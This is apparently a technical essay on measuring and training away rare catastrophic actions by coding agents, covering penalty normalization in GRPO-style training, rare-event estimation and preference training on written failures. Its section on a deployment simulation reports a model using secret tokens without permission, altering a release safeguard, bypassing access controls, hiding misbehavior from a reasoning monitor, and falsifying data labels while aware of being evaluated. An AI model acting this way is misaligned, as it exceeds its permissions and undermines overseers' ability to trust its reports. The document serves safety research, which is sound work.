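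Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually replaces the group's mean with a learned value function, a second network that predicts the reward from each situation. A perfect value function would include the expected penalty, −*pC*, in its predictions. But the network has to learn that number from the same few catastrophes, so it faces the same limit of √(*pN*). If there were no catastrophes in its training data, its predictions include no penalty. After one penalty of 100,000, its predictions for similar situations may drop far too low. Ordinary rollouts would then score well above the predictions and get large positive advantages regardless of what the agent did.

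### Repairs to the normalization

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which uses only the reward minus the mean, without dividing by the group's spread. They wanted to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The change also makes the size of the penalty matter again. In the group of eight otherwise equal rollouts, the catastrophic one gets −0.875*C* and each of the others gets +0.125*C*. In the group with different task scores, the gap between the best and worst safe rollouts stays at 0.6 for every *C*.

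The variance returns with it, because an update with a penalty of 100,000 is 100,000 times as large as one with a penalty of 1. If the designers leave *C* at 1, a single catastrophe has about a third of the weight it had under GRPO (0.875 instead of 2.65), because Dr. GRPO removes a bias that gave rare failures more weight.

Removing the division worked for Wang's agents, but it does not always help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76 per cent of the time after standard GRPO and 0 per cent after GRPO without the division.

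The same paper proposes GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch. Suppose the catastrophic rollout in the table had a task score of 0.7 and a separate safety penalty. Before the batch step, the normalized task and safety rewards add up to 1.60 + 0.38 = +1.98 for the best safe cleanup, −1.60 + 0.38 = −1.23 (after rounding) for the worst, and −2.65 for the catastrophic rollout. This restores the full gap of 3.21 between the best and worst safe cleanups.

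The penalty size *C* still has no effect under GDPO, because it cancels when the safety reward is normalized. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for dementia care, points out that under GDPO a reward with little variation, such as one for safety violations, produces large normalized advantages. This is true of a group with one violation, but a group with none has no variation, so its safety advantages are all zero.

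Designers can still make safety count more by multiplying the safety advantages by a weight after normalization. This weight acts much as *C* did before and brings back the same noise. With a weight of 100, the catastrophic rollout gets a weighted safety advantage of −265. If the other advantages in a batch of 512 are typically around 1, the final normalization then makes them about 12 times smaller.

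*ViRA* also recommends a single scale for the whole batch, because it preserves the ratio between any two advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a case where this mattered. With averaged rewards from many people, one training run diverged under group scaling, while training with a batch-wide scale kept improving. The drawback of a batch-wide scale is that one extreme penalty shrinks the task signal in every group of its batch, whereas under GRPO it would shrink the signal only in its own group.

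Weights are also an unreliable way to set priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and an easier one for short answers. Halving the weight on shortness hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the reward for shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although more answers exceeded the limit. The equivalent for a cleanup agent would be to give the task reward only if nothing catastrophic happened. A successful cleanup could then never compensate for a lost home directory, but losing the directory would count as no worse than an ordinary failure.

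Later work on safety adjusts the weight automatically. Designers set a limit on how often violations may occur, and a weight called a Lagrange multiplier grows while violations exceed that limit (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) proved that this method goes wrong if rewards and penalties are added together before GRPO normalizes them. All the terms then share one denominator, so raising the weight on one rule also changes the influence of the task reward and every other rule. Their method normalizes each term separately before applying the weights. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach for robots.

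On a driving benchmark, Girgis and colleagues' model stayed within the drivable area in 79 per cent of scenes before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89 per cent with the combined version and 93 per cent with separate normalization. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, a PPO version with a learned value function scored slightly higher overall.

Violations in these tests were common, and the researchers aimed for a rate of 1 per cent. Suppose instead that the limit were 1 in a million, the true rate 1 in 100,000 and the batch 512 rollouts. In about 194 of every 195 steps, the program would measure a rate of zero and lower the weight. In the remaining step, it would measure a rate nearly 2,000 times the limit and raise the weight sharply. The weight would move in the right direction on average, but with the same poor signal-to-noise ratio.

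*MDP-GRPO* (2026) reduces noise but adds some bias. It passes each advantage through a curve that levels off, with a larger maximum for violations than for successes. This keeps training stable when the rewards in a group are nearly identical, but it also limits how much any catastrophe can influence training.

### When a larger penalty helps

A larger penalty is useful when the agent already makes the mistake often and the task reward outweighs the current penalty. If the cleanup agent always skipped the check, 200,000 rollouts would contain about 20 catastrophes, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.5. Without division by the spread, raising the penalty from 1 to 200 would then change the favored action from skipping to checking. Once the penalty clearly outweighs the gain, raising it further mostly makes the steps larger.

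Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, show that a penalty can be effective under such conditions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent in a real shell, where fixed rules flagged destructive commands such as `rm -rf` or dropping a database. They normalized the penalty separately from the task reward and applied it only to the tokens of the offending command, so harmless commands in the same rollout were not penalized. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, averaged over five runs, while the number of productive commands roughly tripled. The agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment does not show how a more capable agent would respond.

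That agent took several harmful actions in each attempt, so almost every group contained examples to learn from. Even the improved agent took a harmful action about twice in every three attempts, so the experiment does not test penalties on mistakes that training almost never samples. Heavy penalties can also make inaction the best policy. When Li and Shi trained agents on a penalty without any task reward, task success fell to zero in every run.

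## How can a catastrophe's rate be measured when it almost never happens?

To know whether a penalty or any other remedy has worked, a developer must measure how often the agent still acts catastrophically. Testing has the same shortage of examples as training. An agent that deletes a home directory once in a million tasks has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a deletion. An agent that does so ten times as often still has a 90 per cent chance, so a developer can hardly tell the two apart from a clean result.

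### How much a clean record proves

As in training, the chance that *N* independent rollouts contain no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. After *N* clean tests, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*N*, since an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record.

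| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Catastrophes at that rate in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 150 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent's catastrophe rate is below 1 in a million takes 2,995,731 tests without a catastrophe. At ten minutes per test, 1,000 machines would need about three weeks. If one test ends in catastrophe, the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests in total, and if two do, 6.3 million. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in ten million, well below the claimed limit, has a 26 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in three million tests.

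Measuring a rate takes even more tests than bounding it. As with the average penalty, an estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent requires observing about a hundred catastrophes. That takes about 100 million tests if the rate is 1 in a million, and 100 billion if it is 1 in a billion, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out for the latter rate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

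All these numbers assume that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose a developer runs three million tests, but on only 300 machines. If one machine in a thousand has the fault that leads to a deletion, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 has it. The developer would then see no deletions, however carelessly the agent behaves on a faulty machine.

### Replaying real tasks with a new model

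Developers can make tests resemble real work by reusing real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a *deployment simulation* that compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation starts from tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI chose tasks that involved at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could recover.

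For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn and had each model write a new final turn, using the production version of Codex. Another language model simulated the responses to the agent's commands, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make them accurate. A monitor model then looked for misbehavior in the new turn and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

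In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at severity 4. The counts imply these rates:

| Model | Severity-3 flags | Flags per 10,000 tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6.3 | 4.3 to 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 13.5 | 10.6 to 16.9 |

Astra therefore got 53 per cent fewer flags. If the two counts are independent, the confidence interval for that reduction is 30 to 69 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

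The simulation provides much less information about rarer events. None of the four examples of severity-3 behavior that OpenAI published was a deletion. In them, Astra used a service's secret token without permission, altered a safeguard on software releases, bypassed an application's access controls, and gave an automated helper too many permissions. Even if none of the 34 flags had involved a deletion, the rule of three would only put the deletion rate below about 1 in 18,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 55 times as many tasks.

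The situations come from real work, so the simulation keeps *h*, the chance of reaching a hazardous state, close to its value within OpenAI, though OpenAI warns that outside users bring different tasks. But other models wrote the earlier turns, so the simulation can miss any tendency Astra has to create a danger in one turn and trigger it several turns later.

To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of trajectories, one original and one with Astra's simulated ending, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol.

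The monitor is a bigger concern because it relied on the models' written reasoning to judge their behavior. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed, which the confidence intervals do not account for.

The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, an organization that examines models for deception. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.27 per cent), and Sol did so in 36 of 100 (27 to 46 per cent). If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing, which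 puts its rate with that prompt below about 1 in 6,700.

Apollo nevertheless concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra often recognized that it was being evaluated. More runs would narrow the interval for this one scenario, but they wouldn't show how Astra behaves when it believes the situation is real.

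### Making failures common and correcting for it

The importance weights that correct off-policy training data can also let a tester estimate a catastrophe's rate from far fewer rollouts. The tester alters the agent or its environment so that catastrophes become common, adds up the weights of the catastrophes that occur, and divides by the number of rollouts.

Suppose the cleanup agent deletes a home directory once in 100,000 rollouts, and an altered version does so half the time. If the alteration makes every kind of deletion more likely by the same factor, each deletion gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. About 50 deletions will occur in 100 rollouts of the altered version, so the estimate of the original agent's rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 1 in 100,000. The typical error is 10 per cent. Ordinary testing would need ten million rollouts to be as accurate.

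It is hard to make every kind of deletion more likely, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Suppose half of the real agent's deletions come from a stray `~/` and half from a changed `$HOME` setting, but 99 per cent of the altered agent's deletions come from the stray `~/`. In a sample of 50 deletions by the altered agent, there is a 61 per cent chance that all of them come from the stray `~/`. The estimate is then only about half the true rate, and the sample contains no sign of the error. If one deletion in the sample comes from the `$HOME` setting instead, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about one and a half times the true rate.

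In robotics and driving, researchers usually alter the agent's surroundings and leave the agent unchanged. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests a simulated car that turns left at an intersection while another car approaches. Normally it crashes 1.7 times in a million attempts. The method learns how likely a crash is from each situation, and increases the probability of the other car's moves according to how much they raise that likelihood. This is *adaptive* importance sampling, because the method improves these adjustments as data comes in.

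After about 1,000 episodes, three quarters of the simulated turns ended in a crash. Ordinary testing would need 1,762,193 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one crash, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Over five runs, the estimates averaged about 2.8 crashes per million, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The average had the right order of magnitude, but a single run's estimate could be far off.

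Xu and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts sampling towards the worst outcomes found so far. It produced many crashes, but its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero in every run. They suspect that it had found only some of the ways to crash. Because these estimates agreed so closely, an evaluator who judged methods only by agreement between runs would have chosen the wrong one.

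Corso and colleagues saw the same problem in a simpler task, in which a controller balances a pendulum while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and in one version it falls about twice in 100,000 attempts. The researchers trained a policy to choose pushes that knock it over, and used 50,000 samples per estimate:

- Ordinary sampling was off by 103 per cent on average, which is unsurprising since it should see only about one fall.
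- One learned policy was off by 51 per cent, and almost always too low, because it tended to discover only one direction of falling.
- Two learned policies were off by 10 per cent, because each specialized in one direction.

The approach failed in early experiments when there were many variables to control at each step. That is a serious limitation for language models, which choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

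### Altering the language model itself

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* deals with this by using a language model to generate the failures. The researchers take a copy of the model and train the copy to fail more often, while keeping it as close as possible to the original. They hold the prompt fixed, so the method measures how often the model's own random choices lead to the event. The procedure has five steps:

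1. Sample 128 outputs from the copy.
2. Score each output with a *surrogate*, a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, even if the event has not happened yet. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy gives to this word.
3. Subtract a penalty for the difference between the copy's token probabilities and the original's, and adjust the copy to increase the result.
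4. Raise the penalty if a few outputs dominate the importance weights, and lower it if the weights are more even than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw new outputs from the copy and compute the weighted estimate.

The penalty is there because of the variance of the estimate. If the copy produces the event with probability *r*, the squared relative error is on average

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right).$$

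*D* measures how far the copy's mix of failures differs from the original's, and is zero if they match. Training the copy to fail more often raises *r*, but may also raise *D* if the copy keeps failing in the same way. In the example with two kinds of deletion, *D* is about 24, and reducing the typical error to 10 per cent takes nearly 5,000 rollouts instead of 100.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In most events, a particular token appeared in 10 to 50 tokens of text. Others required three tokens together, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane. The researchers chose the token events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. A language model assigns a probability to every token at every step, including those it doesn't output, so even text without the target token helps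 show how likely that token is to appear.

When GPT-2 was tested on tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95 per cent of estimates made with 128 samples from the trained copy were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in 100 million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation.

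The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest reduction in computation, including training, was elevenfold. Ordinary sampling needed less computation for the more common of these events. Gemma-2 also needed more samples than GPT-2.

A coding agent's rollout may contain thousands of tokens, and small differences between the copy and the original multiply across them. Deleting important data also has no surrogate as obvious as the probability of a single word. The paper suggests using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. That would also increase harmless deletions, which only reduces efficiency. But if the surrogate doesn't cover one way of destroying data, such as overwriting it, the estimate is likely to be too low, and the penalty cannot fix that.

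### Estimating risk across different inputs

An agent also meets new situations, some far more dangerous than others. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this source of risk on its own in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw inputs at random, have the model always choose its most probable next token, and estimate how often that token is a given target. All the randomness is in the input, whereas in Iterative Unalignment it is all in the output. The cleanup agent's overall rate depends on both, through *h* and *q*.

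Wu and Hilton point out that ordinary sampling nearly always returns zero for such events, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>. They also use importance sampling, but shift the inputs instead of the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into six levels, each reached by a tenth of the cases that reached the level before. A modest sample is enough to estimate each fraction, and multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of the event. This method requires a score for how close each case came to the event, which a test that only records whether the home directory still exists does not provide.

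In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs in a small test, rather than provoking the failure or splitting it into stages. For each prompt, they measure an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. For a specific answer, they can calculate this chance directly from the model's token probabilities, even when it is tiny and no sampled response shows the behavior.

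They convert each probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Extending the line predicts how often the worst prompt in a much larger sample will produce the behavior. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces it one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 produces it one time in 10,000. The line then predicts a rate of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

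Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for such prompts, it was that close 72 per cent of the time and too low in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72 per cent of cases. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent does with real tools.

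The forecasts extend to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used. They assume that future prompts come from the same source and that the worst cases are more extreme versions of those in the test. The faulty machines in the earlier example violate the second assumption. If one machine in a thousand has the fault, a test on 1,000 machines has a 37 per cent chance of including no faulty ones. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary machines, and the line fitted to them would not reflect the fault. Importance sampling can search for such a case, but it may also fail to find it.

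### Do weaker agents fail in the same places?

Before any of this work on language models, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) found another source of examples of failure in earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a test of another 300,000 episodes would still have had a 6.5 per cent chance of showing no fall.

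They recorded the starting positions from which earlier versions of the agent had fallen, and trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the position and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated the process until the agent fell. For the typical humanoid agent, this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, or six minutes instead of 77 hours. In a driving simulator, finding a crash took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000.

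They also used the network to estimate failure rates. When a starting position leads to failure only some of the time, the estimate is most accurate if sampling favors positions in proportion to the square root of their failure probability. A position 100 times as likely to lead to failure is then favored 10 times as much, and importance weights correct for this uneven sampling. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

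Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in the random tests, which therefore could not rank those 36. Using the network, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on weaker agents failing in related ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability is a product:

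$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here *g* depends only on the starting position *x*, and *h* only on the agent θ. If this holds, training makes all failures rarer by the same factor, and data from a weak agent can be used to find exactly where the strong one is most likely to fail. Errors in the network's estimate of how rare failures have become do no harm, because the importance weights correct for them.

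The paper's results support a loose version of the assumption. The estimated rates matched those from up to 20 million random episodes, which would be unlikely if the network had overlooked a large share of the failures. But in reruns of the exact starting positions that had led to failures during training, one of the five humanoid agents handled all of them, although it still failed elsewhere. In the driving simulator, fewer than 20 of the old positions were usable, and none led to a crash. The strong agents had learned to handle particular cases but could still fail in similar ones.

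Suppose a weak coding agent mistypes paths, while a stronger one types them correctly but changes `$HOME` as a clever shortcut. A predictor trained on the weak agent might give tasks that invite the shortcut a risk of one in a million and tasks with complicated paths a risk of one in 100. With the square-root rule, the tester would favor the tasks with complicated paths 100 to 1 and would probably miss the shortcut. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. That helps if the overlooked failure is fairly common, but not if it happens once in a million tasks.

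The Astra results give some evidence from coding agents, although Sol is a separate model, not an early version of Astra. Astra, the newer model, received low-severity flags on 13.6 per cent of tasks, against 19.5 per cent for Sol. Flags for deception and for moving data out of approved places were rarer, but flags for searching for credentials were more common. Under the simple product formula, the flag rate in every category would have fallen by the same factor. A predictor trained on Sol's failures would therefore have directed too few tests at credential searches.

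## How can an agent be trained on catastrophic actions it never takes?

A developer who knows what a catastrophe looks like can add written examples of it to the training data without waiting for the agent to cause one. For instance, an engineer or another language model can write a transcript in which an agent types `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ~/`, and the developer can train the agent on it with a penalty. If the agent makes this mistake once in a million rollouts, collecting 10,000 examples from its own behavior would take about ten billion rollouts.

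These written examples are off-policy, because the agent would almost never produce them. An importance weight corrects for this but shrinks the update to almost nothing. Leaving the weight out gives a full-sized update, but training then optimizes a different objective.

### With and without the importance weight

Take an agent that gives the stray `~/` a probability *p* of one in a million. The engineer wrote the mistake on purpose, so its probability under the data is about 1, and the importance weight *w* is 0.000001. In the earlier model with two commands, each observed catastrophe lowered the careless command's score *z* by about 0.1. A written example changes it by

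$$\Delta z = -0.1 \cdot w \cdot (1-p).$$

With the correct weight, each written example changes the score by about −0.0000001, so a million of them move it as far as one real catastrophe would. Halving the rate takes about ten million examples, the same as the number of ordinary rollouts in the earlier table, because the weight makes each example move the score as much as an ordinary rollout does on average. Training no longer depends on a catastrophe happening by chance, but the training signal is no stronger than before.

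Without the weight, each example lowers the score by 0.1. Seven examples halve the rate, and a hundred reduce it to about one in 22 billion. But training keeps lowering the score just as strongly, because written examples keep coming at the same rate no matter how rare the mistake becomes. The update now maximizes −log *p* instead of −*Cp*. Under this objective, reducing the rate from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million, although it prevents only a thousandth as many catastrophes.

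Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that this objective has no upper limit, so training can drive the scores towards minus infinity and eventually break the model. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school mathematics, unweighted updates made it substantially worse as the data became more off-policy. Their method gives good examples full weight and bad ones the importance weight, capped at 1. This keeps training stable, but a one-in-a-million catastrophe still gets a weight of one in a million. They argue that any fixed minimum weight on bad examples would make training unstable again.

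GRPO handles a catastrophic action written for the agent even worse, because it weights and clips each token separately. If the command is `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ~/` and the agent would have typed each token before `~/` with a probability of 0.9, those tokens have weights of 0.9. These are inside the usual band from 0.8 to 1.2, so the penalty makes the tokens less likely. The token `~/`, which makes the command delete the home directory, has a weight of 0.000001, so far below the band that clipping removes the penalty on it.

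Widening the clipping band can also hurt training. In experiments for *BAPO* (2025), a method that adjusts the band during training, including more low-probability tokens with negative advantages lowered performance and made the models' choices lose variety faster.

A KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from a reference model, can make the push stop. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied a broad class of off-policy updates and proved that only two kinds can leave the best policy where it is. One uses importance weights for whole rollouts, whose variance typically grows exponentially with length. The other uses a KL penalty together with a suitable baseline, such as the group's average. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

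$$\pi^*(\tau) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{(R(\tau)-V)/\beta},$$

where *V* is a constant for each task. If a catastrophe scores −1, everything else scores 0 and β is 0.1, a catastrophe that starts at one in a million should end at about one in 22 billion. That is where a hundred unweighted examples would take it, but with the KL penalty further examples have no effect.

This approach explicitly changes the objective, because the result of training now depends on β and the reference model. Cao and colleagues derive a performance guarantee for it, but the guarantee requires a deterministic environment and data that covers everything the candidate policies might do. Both conditions are hard to meet for a coding agent.

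### Where the probability goes

Pushing down an unlikely output also changes the probabilities of all the others. When a full-sized update of strength η penalizes output *y*, a softmax policy's scores change by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other output } i.$$

When training penalizes one output, the score of each other output rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely one gains the most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, for a simple softmax classifier, the penalty always lowers the penalized output's probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. When one output dominates, all the others lose probability. The effect tends to be stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely.

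An agent's most likely output may not be safe. Suppose the cleanup agent skips the check of the temporary directory in 60 per cent of rollouts and performs it in the rest, except for one rollout in a million in which it types the stray `~/`. As before, skipping the check destroys a home directory once in 10,000 uses. The agent then destroys about 61 home directories per million tasks, about 60 by skipping the check and one through the stray `~/`.

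Training the agent on 50 unweighted examples of the stray `~/`, with η set to 0.1, reduces the probability of the stray command to one in 4.6 billion. But it also raises the probability of skipping the check from 60 to 96 per cent, and the agent then destroys about 96 home directories per million tasks. Most of that increase comes from the careful command, since the stray one had almost no probability to begin with. If the agent had started by checking in 60 per cent of rollouts, the same training would have made it check in 96 per cent. The calculation leaves out task rewards and any KL penalty, which could limit the shift.

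Ren and Sutherland simulated a classifier with 50 possible outputs and penalized an output whose probability was about 1 in 100,000. The most likely output became more likely, while even fairly likely outputs became less likely. To look for the same effect in language models, they trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both kinds of answer became less likely. The lost probability went to the text formed by choosing the most likely token at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

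The proposed remedy is to train the model on the rejected answers first, so that those answers are no longer unlikely when the penalties begin. After four further passes of preference training, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. Applied to catastrophic actions, this method would mean teaching the agent to delete home directories, then relying on preference training to remove the habit completely.

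### Pairs, unlikelihood and safe examples

The side effect depends on the training loss. The table applies several losses to the same cleanup agent, with 50 examples and a strength of 0.1 in each case:

| Training examples | Stray `~/` | Skips the check | Home directories lost per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 60% | 61 |
| Stray `~/`, importance-weighted | 1 in 1 million | 60% | 61 |
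| Stray `~/`, unlikelihood loss | 1 in 1 million | 60% | 61 |
| Stray `~/`, unweighted | 1 in 4.6 billion | 96% | 96 |
| Checking first, supervised | 1 in 1.6 million | 11% | 11 |
| Pairs preferring the check to the stray `~/` | 1 in 8.9 billion | 1% | 1 |

*Unlikelihood* training minimizes −log(1 − *p*) for each unwanted token. Its gradient is the unweighted penalty's gradient multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about one in a million here. It causes no squeezing because it barely changes a rare token's probability.

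Supervised training on a safe alternative makes the careful command more likely. This reduces the much more common habit of skipping the check, but hardly affects the stray command. The update shrinks as the careful command's probability approaches 1, so the training stops by itself. But a developer has to know which alternative is safe, and the agent isn't directly trained on what to avoid.

Preference pairs can train an agent on a catastrophic action by pairing it with a safe one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, compared with a reference model. If both answers continue the same history, the update at the first token where they differ changes only the scores of those two tokens, because the effects on all other tokens cancel. Ren and Sutherland note that this cancellation fails when the contexts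 differ, so a careful cleanup in one project is a poor match for a catastrophic cleanup in another.

DPO's push weakens as the model learns to separate the pair, but slowly. With β at 0.1, the push falls to a fifth of its initial strength only after the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The table ignores this weakening. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, likewise finds that the weakening often fails to suppress the gradient from rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from preferred ones.

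The content of the pairs also matters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes models trained with DPO solely to refuse harmful requests. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a similar one, and probability moved to compliant answers. In a smaller test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

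A pair should therefore contrast a safe command with a catastrophic one, since pairing two slightly different safe commands can have the same bad effect. The safe command may also influence training more than the catastrophic one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO and found that the preferred answers mainly determined how it changed. The rejected answers had a clear effect only later, and only on material unlike the training data.

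### A second model that looks for failures

Engineers can write only the failures they think of. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) instead train a second language model, called the proposal, to find outputs with low rewards. Their method, RePULSe, starts from a target distribution that favors bad outputs:

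$$\sigma(\tau) \propto \pi(\tau)\, e^{-\kappa R(\tau)}.$$

The factor π(τ) gives more weight to outputs the current policy is more likely to produce, and the exponential gives more weight to outputs with low rewards. If a catastrophe scores −1, everything else scores 1 and κ is 10, the exponential multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by about 485 million. A one-in-a-million catastrophe then makes up 99.8 per cent of the target. Two kinds of catastrophe with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, so the examples should reflect the agent's weaknesses better than an engineer's guesses would.

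Nobody can sample from this target directly, so each training step approximates it:

1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Importance weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target. The program scales them to add up to 1 for each prompt.
3. An update moves the proposal closer to the target, with a loss that penalizes it for missing any kind of bad output.
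4. The policy writes its own outputs for ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. The policy's update combines the ordinary gradient with a push against the proposal's weighted outputs.

The policy's complete update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big],$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average over outputs from the distribution named beneath it. The second term is a full-sized push that does not shrink as failures become rarer, so RePULSe deliberately gives up the original objective. It can also cause squeezing. The first term limits the damage, because it keeps scoring whatever the policy has come to do most often. The researchers usually got the best results with λ between 0.1 and 0.2, since larger values cost too much average performance.

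In the first experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 added two tokens to "This man is a", and a classifier rewarded non-toxic text. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely changed it, which fits the earlier calculation that progress slows as a mistake becomes rare. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

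The other two experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | SmolLM | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
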